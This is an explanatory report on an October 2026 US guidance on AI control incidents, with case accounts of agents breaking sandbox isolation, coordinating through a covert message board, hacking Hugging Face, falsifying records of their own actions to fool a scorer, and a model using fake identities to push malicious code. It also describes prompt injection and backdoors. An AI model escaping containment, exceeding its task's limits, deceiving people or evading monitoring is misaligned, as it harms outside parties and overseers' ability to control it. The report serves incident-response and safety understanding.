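# The October 2026 US government practices for AI control incidents

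## What the three agencies published and who it is for

On October 16, 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The document, the Key Practices for short, contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents (AI systems that act on their own towards a goal). The practices address control incidents, in which an agent breaches its operator's limits on its task or on human oversight by taking significant actions that neither the operator (the organisation running it) nor an attacker told it to take.

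NIST wrote through its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the NSA through its Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC). The agencies say the document is meant to help leading AI companies prevent, prepare for and respond quickly to incidents in which AI systems act in ways that nobody intended or authorised. All the practices are voluntary, including the ninth, on notifying the government.

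The guidance followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing sandboxes, the closed-off computing environments in which companies test their models. The agencies labelled the text version 1.0 and expect new technical methods to change how organisations carry out the practices. They listed some matters, such as a scale for scoring incident severity, as future work.

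### Agents, training and evaluation

An agent typically has two parts. A generative model, which is a trained network, produces text or code, and ordinary software called scaffolding connects the model to tools such as a command line, a web browser or a payment system. The two work in a loop in which the model reads the task and proposes an action, the scaffolding carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. NIST, NSA and CISA also count a larger system as an agent when it contains several sub-agents and software to coordinate them. The loop matters for safety because an agent's bad decision takes effect as soon as the scaffolding executes it, whereas a person has to act on a chatbot's bad answer before anything happens outside the conversation.

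Training is the process that gives a model its abilities. A developer first has the model learn from a very large amount of text. To make it useful as an agent, the developer then sets it tasks in practice environments, scores the results and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This takes a great many attempts, which computers run in parallel, so people can't watch them all. The model is also still unfinished at this stage, and may have learned to do a task well before it has learned which methods are out of bounds.

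Evaluation measures a model without changing it. The evaluators place the agent in a test environment, give it a task and record how far it gets. To measure hacking skill, they might build a small network of dummy computers and ask the agent to break in. Developers run many such tests themselves before releasing a model and also bring in outsiders. Johnson names METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that Anthropic and OpenAI rely on for safety and security testing.

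Evaluators often have reason to run a model without some of the safeguards the public version will have, such as training to refuse dangerous requests or a filter that blocks them. If a model refuses to attack the dummy network, the test doesn't show whether it has the skill to do so. The developer needs to know, because users find ways around refusals and a thief who copied the weights could train them away. So the evaluators switch the safeguards off or use a version of the model that never had them. A very capable system, perhaps one with instructions to hack something, then runs with little to hold it back except containment, the technical limits that keep an agent inside its intended environment. Some of an agent's riskiest running time therefore comes before its public release. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, reports that the guidance is aimed especially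 at models not yet in use and at models with reduced safeguards.

### The term "super intelligence"

The agencies wrote "super intelligence", or "SI", where most people would write "AI". They did so under an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on September 29, 2026, a little over two weeks before the Key Practices came out. According to the lawyer Jennifer Dickey in *AI by any other name?*, the order requires executive departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with the new term in their letters, websites, reports, policy papers and other documents that are not statutes, as far as the law permits. It does not require them to rewrite existing regulations or contracts.

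The order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" but keeps the definition already in federal law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. A spam filter fits that definition. In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, as Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The Key Practices concern agents that companies are training and testing now, though a reader who assumes the industry's meaning will mistake them for a plan against future machines. "AI" can replace "SI" throughout the document without changing its meaning.

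The White House justified the change by arguing that the technology has outgrown a name coined for something much weaker. Terrill reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026) that some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate. Usage remains mixed. Giella found both terms side by side on federal departments' websites, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". NIST last edited its topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after Trump signed the order. The page has the new title, but its menu still lists the institute's "AI Risk Management Framework". The vocabulary could change again, since the order also gave the president's science and technology assistant 60 days to propose a definition of super intelligence for Congress to write into law.

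### The five stages and the ten practices

The agencies arranged the ten practices in five stages that follow the course of an incident.

| No. | Practice | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Design and Implement Technical Controls | Prepare |
| 2 | Build Organizational and Personnel Response Readiness | Prepare |
| 3 | Monitor for Unexpected Activity | Detect |
| 4 | Validate and Secure Monitors to Improve Operational Integrity | Detect |
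| 5 | Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence | Respond |
| 6 | Mitigate and Shut Down Undesired Activity | Respond |
| 7 | Verify and Strengthen Containment Before Resuming SI Agent Activity | Recover |
| 8 | Coordinate with Affected Parties | Report |
| 9 | Notify Government | Report |
| 10 | Share Information Publicly | Report |

The recommendations are numbered items under each practice's title. The first practice has ten, from 1.1 to 1.10. The stages run in order, but the agencies advise organisations to consult and apply the practices continuously. This makes sense because one company may have thousands of agents running at once and be investigating one run while preparing the next.

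Many items end in a short code such as PR.AA-05. These codes come from version 2.0 of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF 2.0), which lists the outcomes a well-run security programme should achieve and leaves the choice of method to each organisation. NIST issued it in 2024 for organisations of every kind. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a NIST draft (Witte, 2026), lists the framework's six top-level functions as Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Each function is divided into categories, and each category into numbered outcomes.

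A code therefore runs from the general to the specific. In PR.AA-05, "PR" stands for the function Protect, and "AA" is its category for identity, authentication and access control. "05" is the fifth outcome in that category: an organisation sets out in a policy who may access what, enforces and reviews those permissions, and grants no more than the work requires. Security engineers call this last idea least privilege. NIST, NSA and CISA attach the code to item 1.1, which applies least privilege to agents. An agent should be able to reach only the information, systems and tools that its task needs. A company that already checks its staff's access rights against PR.AA-05 can tell from the code which existing control to extend.

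The function in an item's code need not match the stage in which the item appears. Item 1.7, on building the means to block or terminate an agent quickly, is in the Prepare stage because an organisation has to build those means before it needs them, but its code, RS.MI-01, comes from the Respond function. Some items have no code. Item 1.3, for example, recommends giving agents instructions that clearly state the scope of the task and its restrictions. It probably has no code because conventional software does not use such instructions, so a general security framework had no outcome to match.

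The stages also mostly follow the framework. Prepare covers Govern, Identify and Protect, while Detect, Respond and Recover keep their names. CSF 2.0 has no Report function and places communication about an incident under Respond and Recover. The agencies made Report a separate stage and gave it three of the ten practices, more than any other stage.

The second NIST text behind the document is Special Publication 800-61, revision 3 (SP 800-61r3), the institute's 2025 guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents. CSF 2.0 covers a whole security programme, and SP 800-61r3 explains what each of its functions and categories means for an organisation that has to handle an incident. The Key Practices use the codes in the same way as that guide. NIST's bulletin of November 2, 2026, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, reports on a meeting it held in May with more than 400 participants from government,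 industry and universities. The bulletin lists an update of SP 800-61 among the key areas for future work, along with new material to help model developers prepare for incidents.

### The intended audience

NIST, NSA and CISA address the practices mainly to organisations that train or evaluate "highly capable SI agents on long-horizon tasks with limited human supervision". A long-horizon task takes many steps over hours or days, such as writing and testing a large program. Limited supervision means that no person approves each step. Each condition increases the risk from the other, because a long task gives an agent more chances to go wrong and limited supervision lets errors continue longer before anyone notices. The wording covers both large AI developers and outside evaluators who run other companies' models.

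The agencies add that the practices "may also apply" to deployers, meaning organisations that use such agents without having trained them. An example would be a bank that lets an agent work through its accounts overnight.

This leaves out most everyday uses of AI. A chatbot that answers one question at a time runs no long task, and a person supervises it by reading each reply. Translation tools and spam filters are also outside the intended scope, even though they count as super intelligence under the executive order's definition. Whether the practices apply depends on how a model is used. The same model can be outside their scope when it answers questions in a chat window and within it when it works for hours as an agent rewriting a company's software. The statement of audience gives no number for "highly capable" or "long-horizon", so each organisation has to judge for itself whether it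 belongs. That is workable for a voluntary text but would be a serious gap in a binding one.

The NSA described a wider audience. In its press release of October 20, the NSA (2026) wrote that it and the other authoring agencies "strongly encourage all organizations utilizing SI" to adopt the practices, and singled out those who defend national security systems in the military and the defence industry. Taken literally, that would include any business with a chatbot on its website. The narrower statement is the better guide, partly because all three agencies put their names to it and partly because some of the items don't apply to ordinary users. Item 1.4, for instance, advises particular attention to the channels through which an agent could copy model weights, but a customer who uses a model over the internet doesn't hold its weights. Other items apply more widely. A firm that rents an agent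 can still restrict its access, limit its network connections and make sure that somebody is able to stop it.

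## The agent incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By August 4, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had also disclosed that agents in cybersecurity tests had attacked outsiders. In each case the operator had told the agents to hack a practice target, and they went on to attack real companies or people.

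### The test at OpenAI

The OpenAI agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a software flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI uses the results to judge how well a model can hack and what safeguards it needs before release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies two models behind the agents. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use in a version with more safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model of similar size that the company never meant to release. OpenAI said in its technical report that it had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

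The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, and OpenAI meant to keep them apart from one another. But they shared one service, an internal server for installing software packages. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models to hack, and had left out the standing instructions and automatic reviews that restrain its public products.

The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Some were impossible, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), because nobody could exploit the flaw that the task specified. The makers of ExploitGym had not intended any task to be impossible. When agents later began to exchange messages, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198.

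### Early signs from May to July

Agents had started to get around the restrictions two months earlier, during training. On May 8, one agent needed internet access to open the linked files for a spreadsheet it had to complete. It tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed. On May 12, another agent that was missing a different file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload the file. Others found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. By May 26, agents were reaching the internet through a flaw in the server. An internal team saw some of this around that time, but the leaders who later handled the security response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

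On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server to pass messages. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The agents already had administrator rights on the server, and on July 4 their heavy use knocked it offline. OpenAI investigated the next day, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it had found. It resumed testing on July 7.

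### The attack on Hugging Face

A day later, agents had found a new way to leave messages for one another and had regained internet access through another previously unknown flaw in the package server. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the new message board by July 13. Some agents handed out assignments, while others looked for flaws or for login details that people had left exposed on the internet.

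The agents turned to Hugging Face because it seemed likely to host material related to their test. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) described them as looking for the solutions. METR examined the messages and transcripts and concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how they would be checked for cheating. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and took it to mean that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and reject it if they had cheated. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and the break-in did not raise their scores.

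On July 10 an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face users' credentials on the public internet and posted them to the board. The next day, a Saturday, agents used the credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to begin running commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of servers. OpenAI later established that they had copied private data, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and its internal messaging platform. They also altered a private repository and proposed a change to the company's code that never went into use.

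Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that they were going beyond what they were allowed to do. These models write it out before they act, in what is known as a chain of thought, and OpenAI published extracts. One agent noted that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on because it might help with the goal. Another waited to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But METR found that of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part.

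The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions to fool the scorer they expected. METR found successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The ones it noticed were small trials, but it could not rule out having missed better ones.

METR's figures are estimates. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable. OpenAI agreed on the questions with them, set the dates they could examine, and had the right to remove non-public information from their report. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, and the events in training were outside their remit. Still, they worked from what the agents in the incidents wrote at the time, and OpenAI's account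 matches theirs on the main course of events.

### Discovery and disclosure

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. The company cut off the agents' access on July 13. Three days later, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it didn't know who was running the agents or which model they used. It found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

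Hugging Face's investigators first tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the log of the attack, which contained more than 17,000 events. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log included real attack code, so the company ran an openly available model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines instead. OpenAI had switched off such filters for the agents that carried out the attack.

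OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. By then the agents had begun attacking OpenAI's internal systems. On July 19 they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, and an alert about unusual activity there prompted an investigation the same day. The next day, investigating staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two while responding to the break-in. OpenAI had learned of its part in the break-in a week after the break-in ended, and it disclosed that part on July 21.

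On July 28, OpenAI added that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and that models in other evaluations had entered a few more. Hugging Face published a 23-page post-mortem at about the same time (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and METR published their full reports on August 26.

By then OpenAI had locked away the research model, paused part of its training work and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It called the incident a "warning shot". It calculated that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. But the company already had such monitors in July, and they covered many of its training runs and most of its staff's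 use of coding agents, but not this evaluation.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In late July it was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking skill. It ran seven models through them, 122 times in all, and asked each agent to find a protected piece of data inside the network. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and allowed internet access so that agents could download tools.

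In ten of the runs, agents took actions against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions. Two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 from Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation for defensive security work.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack: it tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project, which would have spread the code to everyone who installed the software. The agent researched the volunteers who maintain the project and submitted its code on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. It created several fake identities to press a maintainer to approve the submission. When somebody challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent harmful files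 directly to real people. A separate agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but it judged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being careful.

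The actions began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI notified GitHub and published its report on August 4. It has since searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

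AISI accepted part of the blame. It had not told the agents to stay away from real people, and in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without exceeding its intended scope. However, agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. No agent had to break out of its sandbox, because AISI had allowed internet access, so whether this was a control incident depends on the limits of the task.

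In August, AISI could not tell whether the agent had believed its victims were part of the simulation. Anthropic said in a statement that day, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), that it was conducting its own investigation. Both organisations published their findings on October 23.

AISI's researchers rebuilt the test as a simulation and ran models through it again. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. This makes it hard to explain the July attack as an honest mistake about what was real. The researchers found similar but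 less pronounced results in models from other companies. One weakness of the replay as evidence is that a model that believes it is in a simulation is correct. Järviniemi and colleagues nonetheless advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs in which the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected outsiders. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic and the UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether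 newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. If awareness is the reason, the improvement may not carry over to real situations.

### Anthropic's own tests and other cases

On July 30, nine days after the OpenAI disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into real systems during three of its cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), dated September 9, added a fourth. All four evaluations came from the same outside partner. The instructions described a fictional target and stated that the agent had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

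The case that worried Anthropic most again involved Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one leaked credentials that the agent used to get into a real security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. In a third, an unreleased research model broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties, then stopped when it identified them as real. In the fourth case, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

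In July Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly referred to the internet as a simulation in their reasoning. By September it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Its researchers restarted the PyPI run from various points, each time making it clearer that the environment was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to mention possible harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to the models' biased reasoning and recklessness as well as to the open connection. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents.

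On July 20, a day before it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI revealed that it had shut down another internal system after an agent escaped its sandbox. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an unnamed OpenAI employee as saying that related incidents had "been happening for a while". OpenAI's technical report supports this, describing two episodes in May in which agents in training used Hugging Face credentials that they had found exposed on the internet. OpenAI has no evidence that the second episode was connected to the July attack.

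Booth also recalls a case that Anthropic disclosed in April. An agent running on the company's Mythos model had gained unauthorised access, and the company found out when the agent emailed one of its researchers, who was having lunch in a park. Google and Meta also disclosed incidents over the summer. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documents dozens more across the major AI companies, so the published cases are probably only some of the incidents.

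### Common features

The OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic cases described in most detail all happened in cybersecurity tests with the usual safeguards off. When OpenAI later recreated its test with the instructions and software of its public product, the model was over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the first three of its incidents. It is therefore hard to say how often agents would behave like this in ordinary use, where they have more safeguards and usually no instruction to hack anything.

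Monitoring can run during such tests without affecting the result, so the reason for switching off refusals and filters doesn't apply to it. Yet the employee told Booth that OpenAI ran models under evaluation on a separate system that nobody monitored by default. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch a test while it ran. Monitoring can also fail. Anthropic tested new monitors that read chains of thought and found that they would have missed the PyPI attack, because they also treated Mythos 5's claims to be in a simulation as true.

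Impossible or badly specified tasks came up repeatedly. OpenAI's agents spent most of their discussion on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of AISI's instructions wrongly implied that there was no legitimate solution. Anthropic admitted that it had never tested how its models behave in a cybersecurity exercise that has no solution within the permitted scope and gives mixed signs of whether the setting is real. An agent in that situation should stop and report the problem, but these agents had learned to keep trying, and generally did so until they ran out of time or somebody stopped them.

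The cases differed in how far agents worked together or hid what they were doing. OpenAI's agents cooperated in the hundreds and tried to falsify their records. AISI saw a little of both. In Anthropic's four incidents, the agents worked alone and Anthropic found no concealment.

Detection was slow in all of these incidents. AISI took three days to notice, then acted within the hour. OpenAI noticed eleven days after its agents regained internet access on July 8, although staff had seen warning signs as early as May. Anthropic found its first three incidents only after the runs had ended, by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the January case, which came to light in August while staff were gathering files for METR.

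## What counts as a control incident

Many researchers at the AI companies say hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer, according to Johnson. Settling the number would require agreement on what to count. TechTarget reported in June that Gartner analyst Craig Porter listed the lack of a shared definition of an AI incident among three problems the research firm consistently sees.

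The Key Practices define a control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed, and those actions compromise limits that the operator set. The limits can be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the agent's task or to ensure human oversight. NIST, NSA and CISA add that a control incident can happen while an organisation is developing, evaluating or using an agent, and need not affect anyone outside the organisation.

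### The parts of the definition

Only agents can cause a control incident. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice may do serious harm, but this is not a control incident because the chatbot has only answered a question. The words "one or more" let an organisation treat the conduct of many agents as a single incident. For example, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a separate report for each agent would not have been useful.

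The definition concerns what agents do, regardless of what they believed. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both investigated whether Mythos 5 believed its victims were part of a simulation. The answer matters a lot for correcting the model, but it doesn't change whether the agent acted outside its limits.

The agencies do not define "significant". The word is presumably meant to exclude trivial actions, since an agent on a long task takes many small steps that nobody asked for, such as creating a temporary file. They do name two factors in an incident's severity: which uninstructed actions the agent took, and how much those actions affected internal or external systems. An organisation could use the same factors to decide whether an action is significant. It could not require harm to outsiders, because the definition includes incidents that affect no outsider.

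An action's significance can also be hard to judge at the time. The first note that an OpenAI agent left for other agents in May did no damage, and a reasonable reviewer might have ignored it. Two months later, agents organised the attack on Hugging Face through a message board of such notes. An organisation that judges each action separately will miss developments like this.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any "adversarial source" directed the agent to take the action. An action that an operator orders and later regrets is still instructed, even though it was unwanted. If evaluators set a trap for an agent and it misbehaves, its action is uninstructed even if they expected it.

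Instructions rarely mention every step, and the definition contains no rule for deciding which unmentioned steps they cover. An order to repair a program has to cover reading the program's files and running its tests, or almost everything an agent does would count as uninstructed. But if an order to reach a goal covered every possible means of reaching it, almost nothing would count as uninstructed. The most workable reading is that an order covers the ordinary steps towards the goal that stay within the operator's limits. A step that breaks a limit is uninstructed unless the operator specifically asked for it.

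OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, which probably made the July attack more likely. But such general training does not direct an agent to take any particular action, so the attack still counts as uninstructed.

The limits can be "policies, controls, or security measures". A policy is a rule, such as a ban on contacting outsiders. A control or security measure is usually a means of enforcing a rule, such as a blocked network connection. Some limits define the task, while others protect human oversight, for example by recording what the agent does or requiring a person to approve certain steps. An agent that falsified the log of its actions could therefore cause a control incident without leaving its assigned task.

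An event counts as a control incident only if the AI broke limits set by its operator. The July attack on Hugging Face was a control incident at OpenAI because the agents had broken out of the isolation that OpenAI imposed and gone far beyond the exercise. Breaching Hugging Face's access controls did not in itself make the attack a control incident, because those controls were not OpenAI's. If OpenAI had ordered its agents to attack Hugging Face, the attack would have been a crime but not a control incident.

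Implicit limits are ones the operator never stated but the agent should infer from the task and setting. The definition needs them because nobody can write down everything an agent must not do. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, had allowed its agents to use the internet and had not told them to leave real people alone. If only written rules and technical barriers counted, Mythos 5's fake identities and malicious code might not have been a control incident. They clearly are one when implicit limits count too, because the task was to find data inside a simulated network, and nothing about it suggested deceiving a volunteer programmer.

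Because limits can be implicit, an organisation also has considerable freedom to decide after the event whether one was crossed. A company that wants to avoid embarrassment can say it never set the limit, while a cautious one can find an implicit limit behind every result it dislikes. Item 1.3, on clear instructions, is meant to reduce this freedom by making more limits explicit.

### Actions that an attacker directed

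In their first footnote, NIST, NSA and CISA discuss two ways an attacker can take control of an agent. One is prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions into material the agent will read. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, so it may follow a command it finds in a web page or an email.

In a harmless example from *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (2026), Howard and colleagues gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz and asked for worked answers. One version of the file contained an extra problem that was invisible on the page but that software could extract. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document and solved the hidden problem anyway. An attacker could hide a request to send out customer records the same way.

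The other way is a backdoor, a behaviour that somebody trains into a model so that it appears only in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

The agencies count an action as instructed if it results from an adversarial prompt injection or an intentional backdoor, even though the instruction came from an attacker. They therefore do not treat the action as the primary cause of a control incident. Google's slides for NIST's May workshop on incident management similarly listed prompt injection separately from an agent that makes a wrong inference and acts on it.

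The word "intentionally" limits the exclusion to deliberate backdoors. A model may learn by accident to behave badly in certain circumstances, perhaps because its training rewarded a shortcut. It is then following no one's instructions, so its actions are still uninstructed.

The same action can therefore be a control incident when one agent does it and not when another does. Suppose two agents each send a confidential file to the same outside address. If the first was following a hidden command in an email and the second decided by itself that sending the file would help with its task, only the second has caused a control incident. Investigators may need days to establish which of these happened. When Hugging Face first announced the July break-in, it knew that agents had carried it out but not who was running them. An organisation has to stop a misbehaving agent before it can classify the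 incident.

The phrase "primary cause" leaves some room for mixed cases. For example, an attacker's hidden command might tell an agent to copy one file, and the agent might then switch off the monitoring system because it was slowing the copying down. Switching off the monitor could be a separate control incident because nobody directed the agent to do it, although a responder could also argue that the attacker's command caused everything that followed.

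### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

US agencies already had a definition of a cybersecurity incident, and the second footnote explains how the new term relates to it. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) takes the definition from a 2014 federal law. An event qualifies if it meets either of the definition's two parts.

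The first half of the definition covers anything that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality (keeping information from people who shouldn't have it), integrity (keeping it free of improper changes) or availability (keeping it accessible to those who need it) of information or an information system. The second half covers violations of the law, security policies and procedures, or acceptable-use policies, which are an organisation's rules for using its computers. In both halves, an imminent danger is enough.

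The second footnote classifies control incidents by their source, which is always an AI system, and cybersecurity incidents mainly by their target, which is a system or information. An event can be both. The attack on Hugging Face was a control incident because agents caused it by exceeding OpenAI's limits, and a cybersecurity incident because it compromised Hugging Face's servers and data. A criminal gang that locks a hospital's files and demands a ransom causes only a cybersecurity incident.

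For control incidents that could fall outside cybersecurity, the agencies give four examples:

- An agent manipulates physical actuators, the parts that turn a signal into movement, such as motors and valves, in ways that nobody authorised.
- An agent contacts outsiders without authorisation.
- An agent makes payments or other financial transactions without authorisation.
- An agent exploits a weakness or a wrong setting that somebody introduced by mistake.

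The last example is odd, since exploiting a wrong setting is one of the most common ways to break into a computer. It is useful mainly because it shows that an operator's mistake does not excuse the agent. An agent can still cause a control incident if it attacks a real company through a connection left open by mistake, as in Anthropic's tests.

The two categories probably overlap more than the examples suggest. If a company's acceptable-use policy forbids payments through its systems without approval, an agent that makes an unapproved payment has arguably violated the policy. Under the second half of the federal definition, the payment is then also a cybersecurity incident, even if nobody broke into anything. Whether an event is only a control incident can therefore depend on how the company wrote its rules. An event is most clearly only a control incident when an agent exceeds the scope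 of a particular task without breaking any general rule about computer use.

### Near-misses

A near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. NIST, NSA and CISA include near-misses because they can reveal weaknesses in how an organisation prevents, detects or responds to control incidents. A company that studies only cases where its limits failed will learn about those weaknesses later and with worse consequences.

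An event can fit the definition even if an agent has done nothing. If an engineer discovers an open internet connection an hour before a hacking test begins, the discovery fits because an incident was foreseeable. A test in which the connection stayed open throughout and the agent happened not to use it also fits.

The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" covers many situations if it is read literally. Item 1.8 of the practices advises organisations to expect agents to find and exploit vulnerabilities and incorrect settings frequently. On that assumption, an incident is foreseeable whenever an agent can reach an unrepaired flaw, and a large company could record near-misses continually. Item 2.1 lets each organisation set its own indicators and criteria for both categories, so companies will probably define them differently, and their near-miss counts will be hard to compare.

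The Key Practices use "near-miss" for an event in which control almost failed, whereas in aviation and medicine the term usually means an event that almost caused harm. The malicious code that Mythos 5 submitted to an open-source project was a near-miss in the ordinary sense, because the maintainer rejected it and nobody was harmed. Under the agencies' definition, it was a full control incident because the agent had already gone well outside its task.

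The federal definition of a cybersecurity incident has no separate category for near-misses, although the guide by Nelson and colleagues sorts occurrences into levels. The guide calls any observable occurrence involving computing equipment an event, even a login attempt, and any event with a negative consequence an adverse event, whatever the cause. Analysts often must then decide whether an adverse cybersecurity event is an incident. Because the federal definition already counts imminent danger as an incident, some occurrences that the Key Practices treat as near-misses would be full incidents if they threatened information or a computer system.

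### How the definition differs from earlier ones

CISA published a definition specific to AI in January 2025, in a playbook on how companies and the government should share information about AI cybersecurity. Raunak and Cihon (2026) quote it in *AI Incident Management*, slides they presented at NIST's May workshop. CISA's definition adapts the first half of the federal definition to AI systems. It also covers other systems that an AI system enabled or created, and the information stored on any of these systems.

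| Question | Federal definition in SP 800-61r3 | CISA playbook, January 2025 | Key Practices, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens? | Something endangers information or an information system, or violates law, security policy or acceptable-use policy | Something endangers an AI system, a system it enabled or created, or information stored on them | Agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits |
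| What part does AI play? | None is necessary | Target | Source |
| Does it need an attacker? | No | No, although NIST staff apply it to attacks | No, and actions that an attacker directed do not count |
| Is imminent danger enough? | Yes | Yes | No, this is a near-miss |
| Must it affect an outside party? | No | No | No |

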